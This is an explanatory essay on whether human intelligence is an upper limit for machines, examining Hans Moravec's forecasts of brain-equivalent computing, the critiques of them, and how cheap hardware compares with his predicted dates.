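# Is human-level intelligence an upper limit for machines?

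## What does it mean to say that human intelligence is not an upper limit?

To say that human intelligence is not an upper limit is to say that machines could match people at reasoning, perceiving and acting, and then surpass them at all three. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended this claim at book length in *Mind Children* (1988). He called the point at which a machine matches a person "human equivalence", expected machines to reach it within about forty years, and treated it as a stage they would pass through.

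Moravec (born 1948) spent years working on robots that could barely cross a room. He built his first robot at ten, from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's page *Hans P. Moravec*. For his doctorate at Stanford, he programmed a computer to steer the Stanford Cart, an electric vehicle with a television camera, by remote control. Stanford engineers had built the Cart in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how to drive a Moon rover from Earth. In his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Moravec reported that the Cart had crossed several 20-metre indoor courses, swerving three or four times on each and taking about five hours each time. Outdoors, it went round two obstacles and hit a third. Moravec still introduced the project as "an evolutionary step on the road to intellectual development in machines".

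Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980 to 2005, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers would surpass human intelligence. He had expected this since at least *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977).

Moravec argued in the book that a change in inheritance is under way. Humans pass on both genes and culture, and they store culture in nervous systems, libraries and, increasingly, computers. So far culture has depended on human bodies to carry it. Moravec expected that machines would eventually know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. In his account, the human race ends up "usurped by its own artificial progeny". These progeny are the children of the book's title, and Moravec, who did not mean the prediction as a warning,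 hoped that people might join them by moving their own minds into machines.

### Who wrote "not an upper bound"?

The neatest version of the claim comes from the description that booksellers print with Moravec's book, for instance in a listing for the 1990 edition: "human equivalence is just the beginning, not an upper bound". Moravec probably didn't write it, because the description refers to him in the third person ("Moravec convincingly argues", "the author invites us") and calls the book "one of the most engaging and controversial visions of the future", as publishers do. One database shows the same text as the abstract of an item in the journal *Leonardo* under the names of Truck and Moravec, so readers who find it there will naturally think the words are his.

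Moravec's own wording is close in substance. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that within the next century machines would mature into "entities as complex as ourselves, and eventually into something transcending everything we know". A year later, in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) anticipated artificial minds that would match ours, and expected that our descendants would from then on "design their yet smarter progeny". He saw the limit as belonging to the human brain. Transplanting one into a robot body would solve most of our physical problems, he thought, but leave untouched "our biggest handicap, the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". (The phrase is also in the book, and the page that carries Rasmus's review of *Mind Children* reproduces the passage.)

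An upper limit here means a level of ability that no machine could ever pass, not just one that no machine has passed yet. Someone who believes that human intelligence is such a limit has to give a reason that covers every machine anyone could ever build, and a list of things that present machines do badly is not such a reason. Denying the limit requires only one good argument that some possible machine would do better, even if nobody will build it for centuries. There may still be a higher limit, since physics may well restrict what any thinking thing can do. Moravec claims only that this limit is not at the level that evolution reached in humans.

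### Four questions that people run together

Disputes about Moravec usually turn out to be disputes about several things at once. It helps to ask separately:

1. Could machines exceed human intelligence at all?
2. By how much?
3. By what route?
4. How soon?

Moravec thought that machines could exceed us, and by a margin that we cannot now picture. He expected them to get there through robots that learn to see and move in the world, and to reach human equivalence in about forty years. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

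Amitabha Mukerjee doubts Moravec's timetable but accepts his thesis. In his reading notes on *Mind Children*, he judged that Moravec's predictions were "probably off", and recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted a machine chess champion by 1980 and had missed by what looked like twenty years. He then supposed that Moravec's date was badly wrong too, "say it is 2200", and still found the prospect mind-boggling. The chess example shows why this is consistent, since a machine did eventually beat the best human player, though later than Minsky predicted. Amol Mali, whose 1995 comments appear on the same page, complained that Moravec had promised humanlike robots by 2038 and that "we are nowhere close to that". This was a fair objection to the date in 1995, but it has no bearing on whether such robots are possible.

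Moravec's dates were never very firm. The long description of the book gives forty years, and a shorter one for the paperback gives fifty. Around 2003 his home page at Carnegie Mellon carried the line "Fully intelligent robots before 2050". The forecast moved by a couple of decades but his thesis did not change, which a critic may reasonably find a little too convenient. The thesis therefore has to rest on his reasons for thinking that the human level is nothing special.

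The possibility of superhuman machines also doesn't depend on the route Moravec favoured. He believed that a machine had to move about in order to become intelligent, because only a changing environment would force it to build up a rich stock of knowledge. *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1990) calls work on the control and perception problems of mobile robots one of the best ways to reach general artificial intelligence, by analogy with the evolution of animals. But in *After Life* Moravec named two rivals, programs that imitate conscious reasoning and artificial networks that imitate nerve cells, and granted that either "could solve the whole problem, given enough time". He backed robotics because he expected it to be faster. If it turned out to be slower, or a dead end, that would count against his engineering judgement but not against the possibility of superhuman machines.

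The question people most often forget to ask is how far machines could surpass humans. A machine very slightly better than every human at everything would be enough to show that human intelligence is not an upper limit. But it would be far less strange than what Moravec had in mind, and arguments that such a machine is possible may not show that machines could go as far as he imagined.

The four answers depend on one another in only one direction. Anyone who predicts when superhuman machines will arrive must think they are possible, but thinking they are possible doesn't commit a person to a view on when they would arrive, how they would be built or how far they would surpass humans.

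### Better at what, and better than whom?

The claim that human intelligence is not an upper limit means that machines could surpass people at practically everything human minds do. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody concludes that it is more intelligent than people, because it is superior at only one narrow task.

Some medical programs of the 1980s could diagnose illness about as well as trained people. But Moravec remarked that such a program, given the symptoms of a car that would not run, was likely to prescribe an antibiotic. The program had no information about what a patient is, so it could not detect that the case was outside its field. General ability may therefore be more than a large collection of narrow abilities, partly because something has to recognise which of them a situation calls for, and when none of them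 fits.

Moravec's second example, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), was chess. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. Roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine to find and move the physical pieces. Earlier robots had taken hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed, which put them well below a six-month-old child. A computer could therefore be better than nearly all adults at one task and worse than infants at another, so there was no single answer to whether machines had reached the human level. Moravec expected this unevenness to last, with the robots of about 2040 reasoning far better than people but seeing and moving only about as well.

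His term "human equivalence" sets a demanding standard because it covers perception and physical action as well as reasoning. But the term is vague about which human a machine must match. There are at least three possible benchmarks, and they differ widely.

Human-level intelligence can mean the ability of an ordinary person, of the best expert in each field, or of humanity working together, in ascending order. The chess computers of 1993 fell between the first two. They ranked among the top hundred players in the world, so they would beat almost anyone, but dozens of people could still beat them. The third standard is much higher. No individual could design and manufacture a modern computer from raw materials, or has personally checked more than a small part of modern physics. People do these things by dividing the work and drawing on what earlier people wrote down, the same stored culture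 that Moravec put at the centre of his book. A machine might outdo every living physicist individually and still produce less physics than the whole profession does with its thousands of laboratories, though the comparison is inexact because the machine can also use the written record. Moravec's boldest passages are about this third standard. They describe machines that run their own maintenance, manufacture and improvement, and so do the work of a civilisation rather than of one clever person.

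The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. This definition excludes calculators and chess computers, which exceed people only in narrow fields, as well as a machine that does everything as well as an average person and one that is only slightly better than the experts. The mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in nearly the same way in 1965. Other writers use looser terms. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), for example, refers to entities with "greater-than-human intelligence", without specifying how much greater or by what measure.

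Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It need not outperform humanity as a whole. A great many possible machines lie between one that matches an ordinary person and a superintelligence, and a writer who describes machines as "passing the human level" may mean any of them.

### Butler and Turing

The idea is much older than electronic computers. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that applied the theory of evolution to machinery. Samuel Butler, who later developed the same ideas in his novel *Erewhon*, wrote it under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that machines had advanced rapidly, from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants changed slowly. Human beings did for machines what natural selection did for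 animals, by keeping the useful ones and improving them. They were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that people were making their own successors and would "in the course of ages" find themselves the inferior race, standing to machines as horses and dogs stand to people.

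It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, since he illustrated the vestigial organs of machines with the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe and ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine in the world. Taken at face value, the letter shows that he was certain of the outcome. He wrote that the upshot was "simply a question of time", but he did not estimate how much time. He measured machines by the highest standard, comparing them as a race with the human race. He extrapolated from the speed at which machinery was improving, but faster and more intricate steam engines are not obviously on the way to thinking, and he did not explain what would turn self-regulation into intellect. He also could hardly imagine how machines would ever reproduce without human help, an obstacle that Moravec later expected them to overcome.

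Alan Turing, whose mathematical work in the 1930s helped to found computer science, proposed a machine that would store memories, index its experiences and learn from them. He described it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. The machine would need something like an education and some randomness in its behaviour. Turing thought such machines might one day converse and play games, and he expected them eventually to outstrip what he called our "feeble powers".

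Butler relied on a general trend in machinery, while Turing described a kind of machine that could improve at thinking. Moravec shared Butler's evolutionary picture and Turing's confidence in learning machines, and he added a date based on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

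## How did Moravec estimate when computers would match the brain?

Moravec started with the retina, a small sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated how much computing it does, scaled that up to the whole brain, and used the falling price of computers to predict when a machine that fast would be cheap. Moravec (1998) set out the method most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and the journal that published the paper also printed comments on it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that Moravec had not anticipated objections and that the paper read like a chapter of a popular book, which Moravec replied it was.

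### From the retina to the whole brain

Biologists understood the retina better than almost any other neural tissue, and people who program robots to see had already written software that does a similar job. The retina's light-sensitive cells feed further layers of neurons, which detect edges and movement. Their results leave the eye along the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Moravec took each fibre to report on one point of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions (elementary steps, such as adding two numbers) for each detection, so:

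1,000,000 points × 10 times per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the human retina. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he multiplied by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

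Moravec (2000) later made the same estimate by brain weight. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he put a gram of neural tissue, about as much as a rat has, at 50,000 MIPS. At that rate, a 1,500-gram human brain comes to 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to "almost 100 million" and called a "risky extrapolation".

The rounding hardly matters, because the inputs are even less precise. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, a retina equivalent to 1,000 MIPS should weigh 0.02 grams. Moravec described the retina as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. A disc of that size weighs about 0.03 grams, which would lower the estimate for the brain to about 48 million MIPS. But in the same article he assumed a few hundred instructions per detection, where he had earlier assumed 100, and the higher figure raises the estimate again. The method is precise only to within a factor of about two or three either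 way.

The figure also depends on very good software. 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 100 billion neurons, is only 1,000 per neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons accomplishes without simulating each cell. Vision programs do this for the retina, but nobody knew how to do it for the parts of the brain that plan a journey or follow a conversation. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued that if researchers have to build a whole working brain before they can find these shortcuts, the shortcuts will arrive too late to help them build it.

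Moravec used chess to check his figure for the brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, or about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and took the close match as support for the estimate. This is weak support, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina calculation had given 10 million MIPS for the brain, Moravec could have supposed an efficiency of a third, and if it had given 10 billion, he could have supposed about a three-thousandth.

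### Is the retina typical of the brain?

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over about 25 years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and arrived at roughly 10^12 operations per second. For *Mind Children*, he started from an estimate for the retina, scaled it up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

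Moravec's 1988 figure of 10^13 is higher than the neuron counts he published in 1998 would imply. Those counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of 1,000 and a result of 10^12. To reach 10^13, he must have used a larger ratio or made some further allowance.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, thought Moravec was wrong to switch to volume, since the retina and the brain have differently structured tissue. Sandberg preferred to count neurons. He estimated that the brain has between 10^11 and 10^12 of them, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". But at 1,000 MIPS per retina, Sandberg's ratio gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS for the brain, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's 10^8.

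Moravec did not mention the slip in his reply. He defended volume as the measure by arguing that a large neuron takes about as much of the body's resources as two neurons half its size, so evolution should favour whichever arrangement computes more in the same space. One neuron with ten thousand connections, he suggested, might compute as much as dozens with fewer. This is a reasonable argument for preferring volume to the number of neurons, though it doesn't show that every region of the brain does the same amount of computing for its volume.

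Sandberg also suspected that the retina was a bad sample. It has to be thin, and evolution has refined it heavily, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. Moravec admitted that his estimate for the brain could be wrong in either direction. It would be too high if evolution packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, which it may have done because vision matters so much to survival. It would be too low if the need to stay transparent limited the retina's computing. Bostrom leaned towards "too high" because evolution has probably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought. He later reported that a similar calculation from the early stages of hearing also gave 10^14 for the brain. That agreement lends the estimate some support, but early hearing is also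 sensory processing, so it provides little evidence about the tissue that reasons.

Sandberg's other estimate did not use the retina. He divided the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of about 100 cells, treated each column as one unit, and rounded the number of columns to 10^8. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second and one instruction per signal, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS. This time the arithmetic is correct, and the result is a hundred times higher than Moravec's. The rounding has a large effect, though, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Thirty billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8, and using that figure instead of 10^8 raises the answer about ninefold.

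Moravec disliked this way of counting. He cared about what the tissue computes, "not the fuss in doing it", and a signal between two cells may contribute very little to the result. The same thought lay behind his answer to Paul Hughes, who argued that the microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each neuron, take part in computing and that the estimate should therefore go up at least a hundredfold. Moravec pointed out that he had not started from neurons. He had started from what a whole retina achieves, and whatever goes on in its microtubules has already contributed to that. Hughes could still have said that microtubules do more elsewhere in the brain, but he offered no evidence for this, and another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, observed that all cells with a nucleus have microtubules, including a great many that don't think. (Roger Penrose gave microtubules a part in a different argument,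 that no computation could match human thought at all.)

Other estimates follow the same pattern, in that people who count the brain's signals get larger numbers than people who measure its results. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the product to 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as close to an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as the lower one. In 2005 he added a figure from the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail. At that level of detail, he reckoned, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19. (The sum assumes about a million such columns, so ten billion neurons, a tenth of the number he had used before.)

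Joseph Carlsmith reviewed these methods in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He worked mainly with a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Moravec's 10^14 is near the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. Thirty more years of neuroscience research have not overturned the retina estimate or much reduced its uncertainty.

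### What the price of computing told him

Moravec made the same kind of forecast at least three times, and the first was badly wrong. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976, revised 1978) compared the brain with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-point picture. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer 1.6 million times slower. He also compared how fast each could change state. Forty billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second give 40 trillion bits per second, while the PDP-10 managed about 8.5 million. The ratio is nearly five million, though he described it as about a million.

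The cost of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected the boom in microprocessors to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1978 a million dollars would buy a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. He thought that in ten years it would buy the equivalent of a million of them, "putting human equivalence within reach" by about 1988.

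Computer prices didn't fall as fast as Moravec had forecast. By his own later figures, 1 MIPS still cost about $1,000 in 1990. A PDP-10 ran at roughly 1 MIPS, so the equivalent of a million of them would have cost about a billion dollars, a thousand times his forecast.

In *Mind Children* he was more careful. He now put the requirement at 10^13 operations per second. If the historical trend continued, he wrote, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the second machine as costing $10,000, and the date as 2020 or 2030.)

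Ten years later, Moravec had raised his target tenfold but kept nearly the same date, because computers were improving faster. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his next book, he estimated that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

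A robotics researcher in 1998 had about 500 MIPS. Reaching Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain requires a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. If computing power doubles every year, the date is about 2016. If it doubles every eighteen months, the date is about 2024, and if it doubles every two years, 2033. The assumed doubling time therefore moves the date by up to 17 years, while a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves it by only five years at the eighteen-month rate. Moravec could accept a rough estimate based on the retina because the date depends more on how quickly computing gets cheaper.

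Moravec expected computing power to keep growing, though many engineers thought the growth would level off. He pointed out that engineers had predicted this before. In the mid-1970s they warned that chip features were approaching three micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light used to make them, and that heat and stray atoms would soon ruin the circuits. The industry solved these problems with techniques that already existed in research laboratories, and Moravec expected it to do so again. Bostrom, who was more cautious, doubted that the trend was much use for predictions more than about fifteen years ahead. Beyond that, a forecaster would have to ask what is physically possible.

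| Forecast made | Computing power | Machine | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 10^12 per second | $1 million system | About 1988 | Still about $1 billion in 1990 |
| 1988 | 10^13 per second | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | About $6 million in 2004 |
| 1988 | 10^13 per second | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | $499 games console in 2020 |
| 1998 | 10^14 per second | $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 | $1,999 graphics card in 2025 |

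Moravec's later forecasts were fairly accurate. He noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. Sony's PlayStation 5, which cost $499 at its launch in 2020, does about 10^13 arithmetic operations per second.

Hardware that does 10^14 operations per second costs a couple of thousand dollars in 2026. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, does slightly over 10^14 and has had a list price of $1,999 since January 2025. Shops have often charged a good deal more. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, when Moravec made his forecast, so the list price is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Computing power per dollar has therefore doubled about every eighteen months since then, which is slower than the yearly doubling Moravec saw at the time but fast enough to meet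 his date.

Two things make this success a little less impressive. Moravec took his MIPS ratings from tests on a mixture of ordinary programs, while a graphics card reaches its full speed only on work that thousands of small processors can share. He also expected a humanlike machine to need about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, or 100 terabytes in total. He got the same total by allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. The card has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of that.

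He was also wrong about how the speed would come. He expected general-purpose chips to keep improving, with components based on quantum interference gradually taking over, but the cheap machines that reached his target are graphics processors. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested in the 1998 commentary that specialised chips that users could reprogram might get there sooner. Moravec conceded that special hardware sometimes helps, citing graphics hardware as an example, but thought the advantage "may be fleeting".

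### Did he predict the hardware or the intelligence?

How well *Mind Children* has aged depends on what Moravec thought would happen once the hardware existed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a conversation in which Moravec, in 1988, predicts human-level AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky uses this as his opening example of a kind of forecast he says never works. If Moravec did make that prediction, he missed by a wide margin.

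Several readers thought Yudkowsky's reading was wrong. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called it uncharitable and said the 2010 date came from the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, which concerns computing power. Another commenter pointed to a heading in the book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", and took it to mean intelligent machines by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes AI forecasts, skimmed the book again and took it to predict a personal computer with the power of a brain in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. The pseudonymous writer Gwern defended the 1998 paper, in which cheap hardware is only a prerequisite and the serious research begins once researchers have it. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after his earlier prediction began to look less likely.

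The 2010 reading is hard to defend, because the date that mattered to Moravec was when the hardware would become cheap. He recalled that by the mid-1980s, when he decided to write the book, he no longer thought anyone would devote a supercomputer to AI. In 1998 he explained that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

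How long after that date he expected working intelligence is less clear, partly because he wasn't consistent. In 1998 he told one commentator that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". But in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, at least a decade after the hardware. A reader can call him wrong based on the 2020 remark, but it is too early to judge the 2040 prediction.

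Yudkowsky's main objection holds despite the misreading. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first, which isn't enough to give a date. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects a computer to become intelligent once it can draw that much. The comparison is a bit unfair to Moravec, because the number of steps a machine can carry out matters far more to what it can work out than its electricity use does.

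### Was speed what held AI back?

Moravec answered that lack of computing power had been the main obstacle all along. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, yet the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, roughly the level of an insect on his scale, because researchers' budgets shrank as fast as the price of computing power. They used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Once the price of the machines they used stopped falling and the power available to them began to rise, programs started to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across country. Moravec inferred that the ideas already existed but had needed more powerful hardware.

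Hanson asked which computers were supposed to set the pace of AI progress. If it was the computer on the typical researcher's desk, a government could speed up AI by firing nearly all the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best machine that any researcher could use, Moravec needed to say how good that machine had been. Hanson also asked about the Connection Machine, which some AI groups had before 1990. Moravec had tried one with 4,096 processors and had never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, as much as two ordinary workstations would have given him.

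Moravec built a small model to test the firing proposal. He assumed 1,000 researchers, a budget of $200 million a year, computers that start at 100 MIPS and halve in price every year, and a target of 100 million MIPS. The researchers reach the target in year 20. If half are fired and the money saved buys faster computers for the rest, they reach it in year 19. If only ten remain, each with a supercomputer, they reach it in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could succeed that soon, because AI also needs a great deal of trial and error, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He was in effect conceding that the supply of people matters as well as the supply of computing. Hanson pointed out that the model left out how many trials are needed and what each one costs.

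Hanson also objected that Moravec drew his examples from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought these fields needed faster computers. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs failed for lack of knowledge, and Hanson questioned why faster hardware would help there. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs both enormous speed and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether this knowledge would grow as fast as hardware improved. Moravec said he believed computing power set the pace "under current circumstances", and hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather the data.

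Duch made a similar point. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and "not much came out of it". He said speed is necessary but an intelligent machine also needs the right structure: ways to represent knowledge, space and time, and perhaps a body. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is about a thousandth the size of ours, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence however well its neurons are arranged. AI researchers, he said, had been working with a hundred-millionth of the brain's power. This is a good argument that too little computing power guarantees failure, but Duch had not denied that, and it doesn't settle what else a machine needs once it has enough.

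Chess gives a rough measure of how much hardware and methods each contribute. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano described experiments that compared the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. The modern program could have won that title with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. The old program, run on modern hardware, could have won it for less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware contributed much more than methods. But the result reverses for play at the 2015 standard, because the old program barely improves on a much faster machine. Better hardware and better methods each made the other more useful, and Moravec's graph covers only hardware.

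The evidence on knowledge is also mixed. Language models acquired a great deal of it from existing text, so nobody had to type it in fact by fact, which the researchers Hanson described had feared would be necessary. But this took far more computing power than anyone had in 1998, and an enormous stock of human writing that better chips could not have supplied.

### What cheap hardware confirms

Home computers can now perform 10^14 operations per second, which confirms Moravec's extrapolation of prices. This doesn't confirm his estimate that matching the brain takes 10^14, because the same graphics card would be on sale if the true figure were 10^12 or 10^17.

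By 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. Bostrom noted that it had overtaken Moravec's estimate for the brain, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Moravec could fairly reply that the owners of such machines used them for other things. Still, the episode rules out the idea that human-level intelligence follows automatically, or even quickly, once computers are fast enough.

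A computer fast enough to run a humanlike mind may be much too slow to produce one. In 1998, Moravec expected factories to train robot minds on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than any computer that would fit in a robot, and then to copy the results into cheap machines. By his account, then, the $1,000 computer would run a finished mind, but developers would need roughly 10^17 operations per second to produce it.

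Later forecasters focused on the cost of training. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a network comparable to a brain and compared it with what people could afford each year. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her result as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. This wide range suggests that forecasters can conclude little from the brain's speed alone.

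Only a working program could test the figure directly. A machine that matched people at everything on 10^14 operations per second would show that Moravec's estimate was not too low. If the first such machine needs a thousand times more, he may still have been right about the brain, because early programs are usually inefficient and a better one might need fewer operations. If his figure is wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, the growth he extrapolated reaches the correct figure a decade earlier or later, and nothing about the hardware makes growth stop there.

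## Why would machines not stop once they matched humans?

Moravec expected machines to pass the human level because he saw nothing at that level to hold them back. He gave four reasons across *Mind Children* and later articles: computing would keep getting cheaper, machines far faster than brains are physically possible, machines would help design their own successors, and competition would favor whoever had the better machine. The first two are reasons to expect only more computing power, so anyone who relies on them also has to argue that more power brings more ability.

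### Computing keeps getting cheaper

Chip makers build faster chips because customers buy them, not because they are trying to match the brain. In his 1998 paper, Moravec described how the computer industry came to take steady doubling for granted. Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat the pace, and companies that fell behind lost business. He saw the effect of competition in his graph of computer prices, where the machines of the 1990s lay closer together than older ones, probably because the market dropped slow machines sooner. This pressure would be just as strong after a $1,000 computer matched the brain as before.

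If computing power per dollar doubles every year, then ten years after a machine matches the brain, the same money will buy one about 1,000 times as powerful, and after twenty years, one about a million times as powerful. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. In *After Life*, Moravec assumed a thousandfold gain every twenty years, so a millionfold gain would take forty years. If power doubles every eighteen months, roughly the pace since 1998, the gain is about a hundredfold after ten years and ten-thousandfold after twenty.

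Chips may well stop improving, because factories become too expensive or components can't shrink any further. But those limits have nothing to do with the brain, so it would be quite a coincidence if chips stopped improving exactly when they matched it. Even then, a buyer with more money could link more chips together to get more computing power.

### How much room does physics leave?

Neurons switch less than a thousand times a second. Computer components already switched billions of times a second in 1989, and Moravec doubted that anyone would ever make neurons that fast. He therefore expected a genetically improved human to be only "a second-rate kind of robot", still made of protein and thinking with neurons.

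Moravec also thought that electronics could still improve greatly. In 1998, he described experimental switches that work by the interference of electron waves. He expected them to pack more than a thousand times as densely as the circuits of the day and possibly to run a thousand times as fast, for a combined millionfold gain. Switches made of single molecules might fit a billion times more circuitry into the same space. By 2026 neither had replaced the ordinary transistor, which has kept shrinking. Moravec had expected the interference switches to start replacing ordinary ones before home computers matched the brain, but he thought humanlike robots would probably arrive without the molecular ones.

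In *Mind Children* Moravec went much further. According to the physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, Moravec claimed that machinery built at the scale of atoms would beat human equivalence more than a millionfold, and that machines made from the matter of a neutron star, the collapsed remnant of a dead star, could have 10^30 times the power of a human mind. Penrose called the atomic machinery one of Moravec's "considerably more sober fantasies". He mainly complained that Moravec didn't tell readers which parts of the book were established science and which were wild speculation. John McCarthy, Moravec's former doctoral adviser, had raised much the same problem in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), two years before the book was published. He wrote that many of the ideas for tiny computers involved wishful thinking and that Moravec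 had not sufficiently acknowledged this.

The complaint about the neutron-star figure is fair. In *After Life*, Moravec wrote that nuclear reactions run about a million times faster than chemical ones, so a mind made of neutron-star matter might think a million times faster. The figure's remaining factor of 10^24 presumably comes from the matter's enormous density. Nobody knows how to build a switch out of such matter, or how to keep the matter from flying apart outside the star's gravity.

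Human intelligence would be the physical maximum only if the brain were close to the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking. The existence of components that switch a million times faster than neurons is already a reason to doubt that it is.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec imagined that machines would pass the human level over four generations of "universal robots", with each generation lasting about a decade. These general-purpose machines would do physical chores the way personal computers do office work. He described them in several articles, with the same abilities each time but different estimates of their computing power.

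| Generation | Dates | MIPS, 1993 estimate | MIPS, 2000 estimate | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 (reptile) | 5,000 (lizard) | Moves about, finds and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 (mammal) | 100,000 (mouse) | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 (primate) | 5,000,000 (monkey) | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (human) | 100,000,000 (human) | Reasons about what it perceives |

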